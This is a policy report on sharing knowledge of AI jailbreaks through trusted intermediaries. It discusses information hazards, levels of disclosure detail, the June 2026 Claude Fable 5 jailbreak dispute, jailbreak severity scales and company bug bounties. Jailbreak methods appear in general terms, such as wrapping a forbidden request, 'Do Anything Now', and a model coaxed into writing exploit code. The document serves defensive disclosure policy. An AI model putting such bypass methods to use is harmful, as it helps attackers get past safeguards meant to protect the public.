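# Trusted intermediaries for sharing knowledge of dangerous AI outputs

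## What a warning about a dangerous AI output has to carry

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can give information that would help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Developers train the models to refuse requests for such information, but people keep finding ways around the refusals. Someone who finds one and wants it fixed has to tell somebody, and a report detailed enough for an engineer to fix the flaw would also let a stranger exploit it.

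A trusted intermediary is a body or technical system that receives such findings and decides who else learns of them and in what form. Software security has had such bodies since the 1980s, but AI has few, and people who find a dangerous output often can't even report it directly to the company concerned. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting a flaw and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks.

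### Jailbreaks, safeguards and information hazards

A jailbreak is an input or technique that gets an AI model to give help its safeguards should block. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes the simplest case, in which the user wraps a forbidden request in extra text that tricks the model into answering. A jailbreak of a well-defended model has to get past two safeguards. Training makes the model likely to refuse, and a separate AI system called a safety classifier checks requests and outputs and blocks those it scores as dangerous.

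Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company, which makes the Claude models, deliberately sets its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a further precaution, allowing only those that look very clearly safe. A person can therefore truthfully report having got past the safeguards without having obtained anything dangerous.

A narrow jailbreak unlocks one or a few behaviours, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. "Do Anything Now", an early universal jailbreak for ChatGPT, was a block of text that users could add to a question on almost any forbidden subject. The line between narrow and universal is partly a convention. When Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype classifier system, it gave them ten forbidden questions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if the model answered all ten in detail. Jailbreaks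 can also be transferable, meaning that a jailbreak found on one model also works on models from other companies. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) attributes this to similarities in the models' internal workings.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), defined his term "information hazard" as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of the types he listed matter for AI warnings. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all that a suitably prepared person needs; sometimes it is enough to show that a thing is possible. An attention hazard arises even from published facts, because an adversary has a vast number of possible ways of doing harm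 to search through, and drawing attention to one shortens the search. Bostrom added that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire because an adversary who notices the concealment infers that the secret is valuable, so an intermediary cannot make itself safe simply by keeping quiet.

### Four kinds of finding

A person with something to report may be holding any of four things, and different people need to know of each.

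Every developer whose model is vulnerable to a jailbreak needs to know about it, because the developer can change the model's safeguards. Governments also need to know about serious jailbreaks, and eventually so do the model's users, but most of them don't need the jailbreak text itself.

A set of hazardous test prompts is a list of questions that no model should answer. Testers use it to measure the safeguards of one model after another, and engineers can train classifiers on it, but hardly anyone else needs it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives results for each model, while the company keeps the test items private so that they stay out of the models' training data. Bostrom's attention hazard is another reason to keep such a list private, because a list written by experts shows which questions they think are most worth asking.

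A dangerous output is the answer itself, and very few people need to see it, but someone with the right expertise has to confirm that it is correct and as harmful as it looks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who both work at research non-profits and have experience attacking the safeguards of leading models, propose bringing in outside specialists for this in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026).

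Evidence that a model has a dangerous capability, such as finding software flaws that no other tool finds, is most useful to governments and to those who defend the likely targets. They have reason to prepare even after a jailbreak is closed, because the capability remains in the model, and CNAS suggests that government could help harden those targets. Such evidence means little without a baseline of what attackers can already do with existing tools. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A model that could find it just before then would have helped attackers a great deal, but one that finds it today gives them nothing because every scanner detects it.

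Warnings tend to mix these kinds of information. The report that led the US government to put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 described a jailbreak, but much of Anthropic's response concerned capability. The company said weaker models could do the same.

### Six levels of detail

Warnings can differ in how much of a finding they include. Suppose a company sells public libraries a reading assistant called Marlow, which must never reveal the culprit in a detective novel. A reader discovers that Marlow reveals the culprit if she asks for a costume list.

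| Level of detail | The Marlow warning | What a defender can do | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw exists | Readers can get Marlow to spoil endings | Start looking, and watch for signs of use | Encouragement to try |
| Severity | It works for most novels, seven times in ten, and takes no skill | Decide how urgently to act | A reason to pursue this flaw over others |
| Affected models | Marlow and two rival assistants | Warn the rivals, and the libraries that use them | A list of targets |
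| Class of technique | Asking for some other document that gives the ending away | Test for variants and train a classifier on the pattern | A direction to search in, which may be enough for a skilled person |
| Exact prompt | "List the costumes for the last scene of a stage version, character by character" | Reproduce the flaw, block it, and check later that the block still holds | A working attack that needs no skill |
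| Output | "The vicar: black coat, handcuffs" | Confirm that the answer is right and judge the harm | The secret itself, with no further need of Marlow |

Disclosing only that a jailbreak exists carries little risk. CNAS holds that all models are in principle vulnerable, so an attacker learns little from hearing that a particular model is. It can be riskier to disclose that a capability exists, even without details, because, as Bostrom argues, showing that something is possible is sometimes valuable in itself.

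Severity is hard to convey because, until recently, AI flaws had no common scale like software's Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, running from CJS-0 to CJS-4. In November, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had also proposed a CVSS-style rating. SecurityBrief UK gives two of Anthropic's examples: a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, and a harmless exercise typical of common tutorials rates CJS-0. Anthropic's draft scores four things, including how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. That score runs from zero for a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential to full marks for a public one, so a careless warning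 can raise the severity of the flaw it describes.

Practice varies on whether to name the affected models. FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave runs, names them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four leading models by what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. *Unvalidated Trust*, a study of failures in language-model systems, withholds the key that matches models to providers. A ranking shows attackers which models are cheapest to jailbreak. Unlike a private warning, it also informs customers about the security of what they are buying and puts pressure on the lowest-ranked companies.

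Defenders' and attackers' interests conflict most directly over the class of technique. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose confidentiality agreements that cover harmful outputs and full prompts but let researchers describe their work at a high level once a fix is in place or an agreed period has passed. This seems a sensible place to draw the line, though it leaves some risk, because a high-level description is what Bostrom means by an idea hazard, and a capable attacker may reconstruct the rest. The agreements would still withhold the attack that anyone can copy. CNAS draws a similar distinction when it judges severity partly by whether a technique or a finished prompt is public.

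A test that FAR.AI ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows how much the finished prompt adds. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that a public jailbreak for the model's predecessor worked unmodified on the new model, so anyone able to send it requests could use the jailbreak without understanding why it worked. Sharing the output is even worse, because fixing the model later does not take back instructions already in circulation.

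One finding can go to different audiences at different levels, and a warning does not have to move through these levels in order. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) shared its findings at more than one level on a small scale. Its public materials contained cleaned-up prompts, scoring rules and summary figures. A restricted set with full transcripts went only to affected providers and to peer reviewers under confidentiality. The study also offered reviewers and providers a cryptographic commitment to the restricted archive, which lets an auditor later confirm that everyone received the same unaltered data without making it public.

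### Why software disclosure fits badly

The established way to handle a similar problem in software security is coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the affected company first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. This process works less well for jailbreaks in several ways.

A software flaw is usually either present or absent, but Marlow's appears seven times in ten. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, note that machine-learning models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states, and that users expect them to make some mistakes, so a single bad answer proves little. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, therefore want reports to state how often the bad output appears. Their standard report also asks how to reproduce the flaw, which for a jailbreak normally means giving the exact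 prompt. It is less clear how high the rate must be to count. OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of one related fault, in which an outsider's text hijacks an AI agent working for someone else, only if the attack succeeds at least half the time. That threshold would be far too high for help with a chemical weapon. In November 2026 Gray Swan put the chance of a break within one attempt at chemical misuse at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance in a single attempt. An attacker would then have a 50% chance of success after about 50 attempts on Astra and 12 on Neon. Real attempts are not independent, so these figures are rough, but they show that a patient attacker can have a good chance of success even when each attempt is unlikely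 to work.

A warning also has to identify whose models have the flaw. Software products share faulty components too, but Cattell and colleagues describe a standard naming scheme that lets an organisation check quickly whether it runs an affected product. No such list exists for a jailbreak, so someone has to try it on each model. Telling only the first company found to be affected leaves the others exposed. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, an Infosecurity Magazine article, summarises a post in which two British agencies, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute, left questions open, including how to handle attacks that transfer between models.

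Coordinated disclosure also depends heavily on the patch, because its release marks when it is safe to discuss the flaw. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warned that patches for machine-learning systems often fix the flaw only partly and cost money or reduce performance. Anthropic's experience in June 2026 supports this. Within about two and a half weeks, it had a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests than before. The company thinks that making any model fully robust is probably impossible.

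Developers and outside researchers disagree about how quickly jailbreaks can be fixed. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google excludes jailbreaks from the programme, which it considers the wrong format for content problems. Google has also said that fixing them takes long-term effort. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic's fix suggests that they are right about speed, at least for a narrow jailbreak, but it does not provide a definite point at which the jailbreak is fixed. Outsiders may not be able to tell what has changed. Cattell and colleagues note that users of a hosted model cannot see which version they are using, and that nobody can reproduce the original fault after a repair.

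Reproducing the output raises the most awkward problem, because the proof that a jailbreak works is the dangerous answer itself. CSET observed that defenders can confirm an ordinary software flaw without exploiting it, but that this seems less true of machine learning. Anthropic's test for whether a jailbreak was universal required detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Every engineer, rival company or government tester who repeats such a check produces the material again and then has to store or destroy it. Testing with a harmless question instead doesn't show whether the jailbreak works, because a classifier built to catch weapons questions would let the harmless one through anyway.

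Any intermediary has to answer four questions. The first is which kinds of findings to share, and in how much detail. The second is whom to admit, since each new recipient might leak the information but defenders left out stay exposed. The third is who decides how serious a finding is and when others may hear of it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a motive to understate severity because a successful jailbreak embarrasses them, but finders who want credit and governments with secrets to keep have their own motives. The fourth is how the arrangement can fail. Information can leak, or a report can sit unread in a company's inbox, which is much harder for outsiders to notice.

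## The Claude Fable 5 jailbreak report of June 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, one of the world's most capable AI models, was off the market for nearly three weeks because of a jailbreak report. No intermediary handled the report. The company that found the jailbreak told Anthropic and then the government, but Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious it was and had no agreed way to find out.

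### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June with Claude Mythos 5. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few organisations that use it for cyber defence, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was for general use, so its safety depended on the safeguards that kept users away from the model's most dangerous abilities.

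According to CNAS, the technical document that accompanied Fable 5 already described a jailbreak of those safeguards by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had developed it for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks that the model carries out as an agent. Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak and that narrower ones were unavoidable. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had told the government about the planned release several times and that the government did not object.

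Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 that week and found a way past its safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI*, a reconstruction for Fortune, that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. The government learned of this on Thursday 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and stressed that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's most advanced models.

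At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios. CNAS understood that several other companies had also jailbroken the model, but Anthropic believed that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

Accounts of Friday 12 June conflict too. An administration official told Axios that officials had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that a 1 p.m. call gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get government approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national.

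Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it had suspended both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. The government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model.

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

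In the same week as the Amazon report, a researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" publicly claimed to have defeated Fable 5's classifiers, according to HEAL Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Jailbroken to Generate Stack Exploits*. This was separate from Amazon's finding, which Anthropic says led to the export controls.

### How serious was it?

The government's public case rested largely on who had reported the jailbreak and how Anthropic had responded. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the administration, wrote that the warning came from a highly credible partner that both Anthropic and the government trusted. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks also said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that it reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused. A source familiar with the government's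 thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and told Axios that a fix or a pause would have avoided the affair.

None of this describes what the model had produced. An administration official also told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Officials therefore seem to have worried less about the particular answers in Amazon's report than about the capability behind the safeguards, which the report suggested people could reach.

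In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the evening of 12 June, Anthropic said that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The company said it had reviewed a report that it believed had prompted the order, and had confirmed that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could give comparable answers. It added that new releases would essentially stop across the industry if the government held every developer to this standard.

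Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, largely agreed. After reading the Amazon report, she told Axios that the researchers found vulnerabilities by asking the kinds of questions that defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Her opinion deserves to be taken seriously, but her review was not neutral, because Anthropic chose her and gave her the report.

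Anthropic published fuller evidence on 30 June. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic gave the same tasks to less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

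This is good evidence that the answers in the report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence that the jailbreak was harmless. A test on flaws that weak models can find cannot show what the same technique would have drawn out of Fable 5 on harder code. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos-class models. That may well be right, but checking it properly would mean trying the technique, and variations on it, against flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find.

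The exploit code is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account. The company described the jailbreak as a minor intrusion into its "safety margin", the band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution, and said it had involved only routine defensive work. But in July, Anthropic listed exploit development among the high-risk activities it wants Fable 5 to refuse, and said it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. So the safeguards appear to have let through something they were supposed to block, even if this exploit was of no use to anyone.

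The government had technical staff who could look into such questions. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic changed them. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agree that both versions are "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when their Secretary restricted the model. But this is Anthropic's summary of their view, and it contains no measurements. Fable 5 also held up well on FAR.AI's leaderboard, which is more independent but dates from late July, after Anthropic changed the safeguards.

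Anthropic worked closely with the government on the fix, a classifier that blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8 instead. But Opus 4.8 is one of the models that Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit, so the classifier may do little about the findings in Amazon's report. It is more useful if the technique could have produced something worse, which Anthropic doubts. Otherwise its main benefit was to help end the export controls, and the burden falls on programmers whose harmless requests it blocks.

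### Anthropic's draft severity scale

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of a common standard, without which developers could not agree on which jailbreaks to fix first and governments had no agreed point at which to act. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that it was drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. That work produced the July draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which assessors use to score each jailbreak on four axes.

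| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | It gives expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth of capability gain | How many different offensive tasks the technique works for | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
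| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get hold of the technique | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

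The first axis, capability gain, concerns expertise in hacking, while the third, ease of weaponisation, concerns expertise in using language models. A jailbreak that needs a very skilled prompter could still produce results that impress a professional hacker.

The assessors add the four scores to get a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. But if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy or public the technique is.

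Assessors can raise the calculated level if they think the formula understates the real risk, but they cannot lower it. Anthropic gives several possible reasons for raising it. A narrow, unreliable jailbreak might still have revealed one devastating flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak might exploit something so basic to the model that a fix will take a long time, or it might become much worse when combined with another open finding.

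This rule seems a sensible precaution because developers have a motive to understate severity. However, it only takes effect once somebody has scored the axes, and the capability gain score can end the assessment by itself. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the finding in the Amazon report had zero capability gain and was CJS-0. Officials who disagreed would have to argue that the score should reflect what the technique could have extracted from Fable 5, as well as what it did extract in Amazon's tests. The draft defines capability gain by what a single successful jailbreak gives an attacker, which favours Anthropic's reading.

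A jailbreak's rating on the scale can change over time even if the model behaves identically. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that made a model find the Log4Shell flaw would have been severe in December 2021 but is CJS-0 today. That is the right result for deciding what to fix this week, but it means that ratings need dates and that old ratings will often be too high.

Since other AI models count as existing tools, a jailbreak of a well-defended model becomes less severe on this scale whenever a competitor releases an equally capable model with poor safeguards. The attacker does gain less from the jailbreak in that case. But if every developer judged its own flaws against what is already available elsewhere, the least careful developer would set the standard for all of them.

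### How secrecy changes the score

Discoverability is the axis that matters most to an intermediary, because the way people handle a finding changes its score. Suppose two researchers discover equally powerful jailbreaks, and one reports hers privately while the other posts his online. His scores higher on discoverability and may fall into a higher band. Anthropic says it will use the scale to calibrate its response, so it may also fix his jailbreak sooner.

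That is reasonable, since strangers can already use the public jailbreak. But the researcher who behaved responsibly may have to wait longer, and she may conclude that threatening to publish is the best way to get a company's attention. If her technique later leaks, its severity will jump when the developer may have done little about it. An intermediary would face this problem with every confidential finding it held. Each would score lower because the intermediary was keeping it secret, and a single breach could raise the severity of them all at once.

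The draft is also ambiguous about techniques that are both easy to find and confidential, which qualify for full marks and for zero. The Amazon technique is arguably one of them. Anthropic called the jailbreak relatively simple, and Moussouris said that it amounted to asking normal defenders' questions, but Amazon had not published it. A zero seems wrong here, because Amazon's silence does nothing to stop somebody else from stumbling on the same idea. (Anthropic itself summarised the technique in its public statement of 12 June. The model went offline that evening, so this probably did little harm.)

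One solution would be to give a jailbreak two scores, one for what it does and another for who has it. CVSS, which Anthropic cites as a precedent, similarly gives a base score for the flaw and treats the availability of attack code as a separate factor that can change over time. With two scores, the developer would see that a confidential jailbreak was dangerous but that there was still some time to fix it.

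Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's proposal with CVSS and two newer systems. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a software flaw in the next 30 days. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a series of questions to reach a decision, such as whether to fix a flaw immediately or at the next scheduled update. An approach like SSVC might have been more useful in June than a severity score, since the immediate question was whether to leave Fable 5 online while Anthropic worked on a fix.

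### The CNAS axes, and the draft since July

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS had published its own proposal to judge jailbreaks on universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. "Unlocks" closely resembles Anthropic's "capability gain". It measures how dangerous the resulting content is and gives little weight to capabilities already available elsewhere. "Universality" resembles Anthropic's "breadth", but breadth counts only cyberattack tasks, while universality also covers whether a jailbreak works across unrelated domains, such as hacking and biological weapons. An intermediary that received findings of every kind would need the wider measure.

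Depth measures whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, for a conversation of several turns, or for a long task in which the model acts as an agent. Anthropic's draft of the CJS scale has no equivalent, which is a significant omission. A jailbreak that yields one forbidden answer leaves the attacker with most of the work to do, but one that keeps working through a long agentic task could have the model carry out much of an attack. The scores for capability gain or ease of weaponisation might capture some of this difference, but a separate axis would make it harder to miss.

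Diffusion is CNAS's version of discoverability, but it accounts for secrecy better. It depends on how many people can obtain or reproduce a jailbreak, from one sophisticated team to less capable groups that share their methods. A technique simple enough for many people to reproduce can therefore score high even if its finder keeps it secret. However, CNAS gives no rules for scoring its four axes or combining them, so two assessors could agree on all four and still disagree about the overall severity.

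Neither proposal scores jailbreaks by the number of companies affected. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a scoring scheme from an AI bug-bounty programme, treats this "blast radius" as a core part of severity, because a tactic that breaks ten models is more dangerous than one that breaks a single model. An intermediary would also need this information to decide whom to warn. But CNAS wants the government to test each reported jailbreak on models from across the industry, as part of a standing process for such incidents.

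The Frontier Model Forum's November proposal appears to succeed Anthropic's draft. Ferreira reports that it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which correspond to the first three axes of the CJS scale. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all belong to the Forum, so the proposal probably grew out of their joint work, but it is still only a proposal and would be used to grade their own products.

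In August the White House announced its own framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier AI models but decided not to release it publicly, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*. There may be good security reasons for this, since a list of worrying capabilities is itself an information hazard. But a shared scale helps to prevent disputes only if each side can see how the other applies it, and outsiders cannot check officials' judgements against an unpublished framework.

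### What an intermediary could have settled

An intermediary could have dealt with several parts of the June dispute quickly, starting with what the evidence was. The government's letter gave no specific details, so Anthropic had to infer which report had prompted it. If an intermediary had received the report from Amazon, it could have confirmed to both sides that they were discussing the same document. It could also have found out whether the other companies that called had their own evidence or were passing on Amazon's.

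It could also have run the comparison with weaker models. This doesn't take long, as Anthropic had already confirmed by the evening of 12 June that GPT-5.5 could match the results. The same finding would have been harder to dismiss as self-serving if it had come from a neutral tester. A good tester would then have tried the technique on harder code, the experiment most relevant to the officials' fears. The result might have favoured either side, and if the technique had found flaws that no other model could find, Anthropic would have had to accept that the jailbreak was serious.

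An agreed scale would also have helped with choosing a response. CNAS lists options that range from patching a jailbreak, through restricting access to users with verified identities, to taking a model offline. In June the government used export controls, which were an odd choice for this purpose because they apply based on nationality. They targeted users such as a French hospital's security team, but not an American criminal with the jailbreak. The controls stopped both only because Anthropic could not distinguish its users by nationality.

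Other parts of the dispute were political, and better evidence might not have changed them. Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the government had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied that this had anything to do with the export controls. Anthropic and the administration also disagreed about who could use Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the administration had approved, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. According to the same report, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, the Amazon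 report may have prompted the controls without being the main reason for them.

A severity scale also cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. According to press accounts during the talks, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible at present. Under that standard, even a CJS-0 jailbreak would disqualify the model, so measuring severity would make no difference. Anthropic's preferred standard would tolerate minor jailbreaks indefinitely, which is easier to accept for a company that profits from the model than for an official who would have to answer for an attack on a bank. An intermediary can tell both of them how severe a jailbreak is, but someone with political authority has to decide how much severity to accept.

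It was also unclear whether the government had the authority to issue the order. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers not designed for publicly accessible AI systems. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a statutory process with clear rules, which only Congress can create.

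## Company bug bounties under confidentiality agreements

Most people who find a jailbreak can only report it to the company whose model they have broken, whereas Amazon's chief executive could take one to the Treasury Secretary. For jailbreaks that could help with biological or chemical weapons, the main route is a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report flaws. The company receives and grades reports about its own models, and controls who else can learn of them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, and that both require bounty participants to sign a confidentiality agreement.

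### One submission, from application to payment

A microbiologist who believes she can talk Claude into answering questions about biological weapons has to apply to Anthropic's bug bounty before she can prove it. Anthropic (2025) asked for people with experience of jailbreaking language models, and said it was keeping the bounty invite-only so that it could give timely feedback.

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 describes the next steps. She signs the confidentiality agreement and opens an account with an email address from HackerOne, the company that hosts the bounty. Anthropic gives her free access to a version of the model where it can watch her attempts, including the failed ones, and train its safeguards against them. She may use the account only to try to get the model to answer eight harmful biological questions that Anthropic supplies. On average, more than 100 people a month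 did this between May 2025 and the report's publication.

HackerOne hosts the bounty and helps to bring in participants. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* presents this kind of testing as a way to draw on a wider community of security and AI researchers. Because HackerOne hosts programmes for many companies, it might be well placed to notice when two of them have the same problem, but Anthropic's account does not include this in HackerOne's role.

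An automated grader then judges how informative the model's answers are. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the grading in an earlier public challenge, which used eight questions about chemical weapons. The grader checked each answer against a list of details that recur when a model without safeguards answers the same question, and passed answers that contained enough of them. A company that grades this way has to keep its own notes on what a good answer to a forbidden question contains.

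In that challenge, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, but only four answered all eight. Those four needed about 50 hours on average. They also got feedback from the grader as they worked, which a real attacker would not have, and the sixth question took at least 40 rounds of it.

If our microbiologist succeeds, Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and less for one that works on fewer questions. In May 2025 the maximum was $26,000, which Anthropic calculated as $520 an hour for a skilled attacker who needed 50 hours. The same calculation today gives $900 an hour, but only for people who succeed, and the challenge suggests that few do. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company pays because finders might otherwise sell a jailbreak or never report it. Anthropic also hires firms to watch black markets, partly to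 learn whether jailbreaks sell for more there than its bounty pays.

To fix a reported flaw, a company can have a language model write many variations on the attack and then train a classifier on them. The classifier blocks similar attacks and, to a lesser degree, different ones. In May 2025 Anthropic said that it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, but that deeper flaws would take weeks or months. By February 2026 it acknowledged that jailbreaks found privately had taken longer to fix than it had hoped, and it was still working on the latest one. It knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak of these classifiers in that time.

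OpenAI's bounty works much the same way. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign a confidentiality agreement if accepted. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened in April 2026, offered $25,000 to the first participant to find a single prompt that would get answers to all five biological questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation.

In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000. GPT-5.6 became the only model in scope at the end of that month. OpenAI said it would tell participants about later changes, so outsiders may not know whether the bounty covers its newest models. OpenAI also has a public bounty for safety problems, but it excludes jailbreaks from that bounty and refers people interested in them to its private programmes.

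### What participants may not say

The microbiologist still cannot talk about her work after she is paid. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, participants in Anthropic's programme may not disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside it without the company's express consent. OpenAI's agreement covers every prompt, output, finding and communication. Neither agreement clearly permits a finder to warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

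Some secrecy is easy to justify. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept it until the company has had time to fix the jailbreak. The test questions are also sensitive, because Anthropic withholds details of the biological threats that worry it most, to avoid encouraging attempts, and its eight questions would presumably reveal some of them. Secrecy about jailbreaks may be justified even after a fix. Anthropic has found that many of them exploit overlapping weaknesses, so an old jailbreak might help an attacker find a new one.

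However, these arguments are about keeping material from the public. They are not reasons to make a finder get permission before warning another AI company, which is a defender and may be the only party able to fix its own model. Anthropic is much less strict about this in other channels. The table compares its biological bounty with two of them: the ordinary security bounty, whose terms Anthropic updated in May 2026, and the channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which Anthropic opened after the export-control dispute. The table gives the cyber channel's terms as Barton-Cooper and Gleave report them.

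| | Ordinary software flaws | Biological jailbreaks | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | The public | Approved applicants | Anyone |
| Separate confidentiality agreement | None mentioned | Required | None |
| Payment | Yes | Up to $45,000 | None |
| Warning other affected companies | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed |
| Publication | Once Anthropic confirms the timing | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Once the finder and Anthropic agree on timing |

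An earlier Anthropic disclosure policy asked anyone who found a flaw that affected several AI services to report it separately to each organisation. When Anthropic's researchers find flaws in other people's software, the company generally waits 30 days after a patch before it publishes full technical details. Its biological bounty gives finders no comparable date for publishing their findings.

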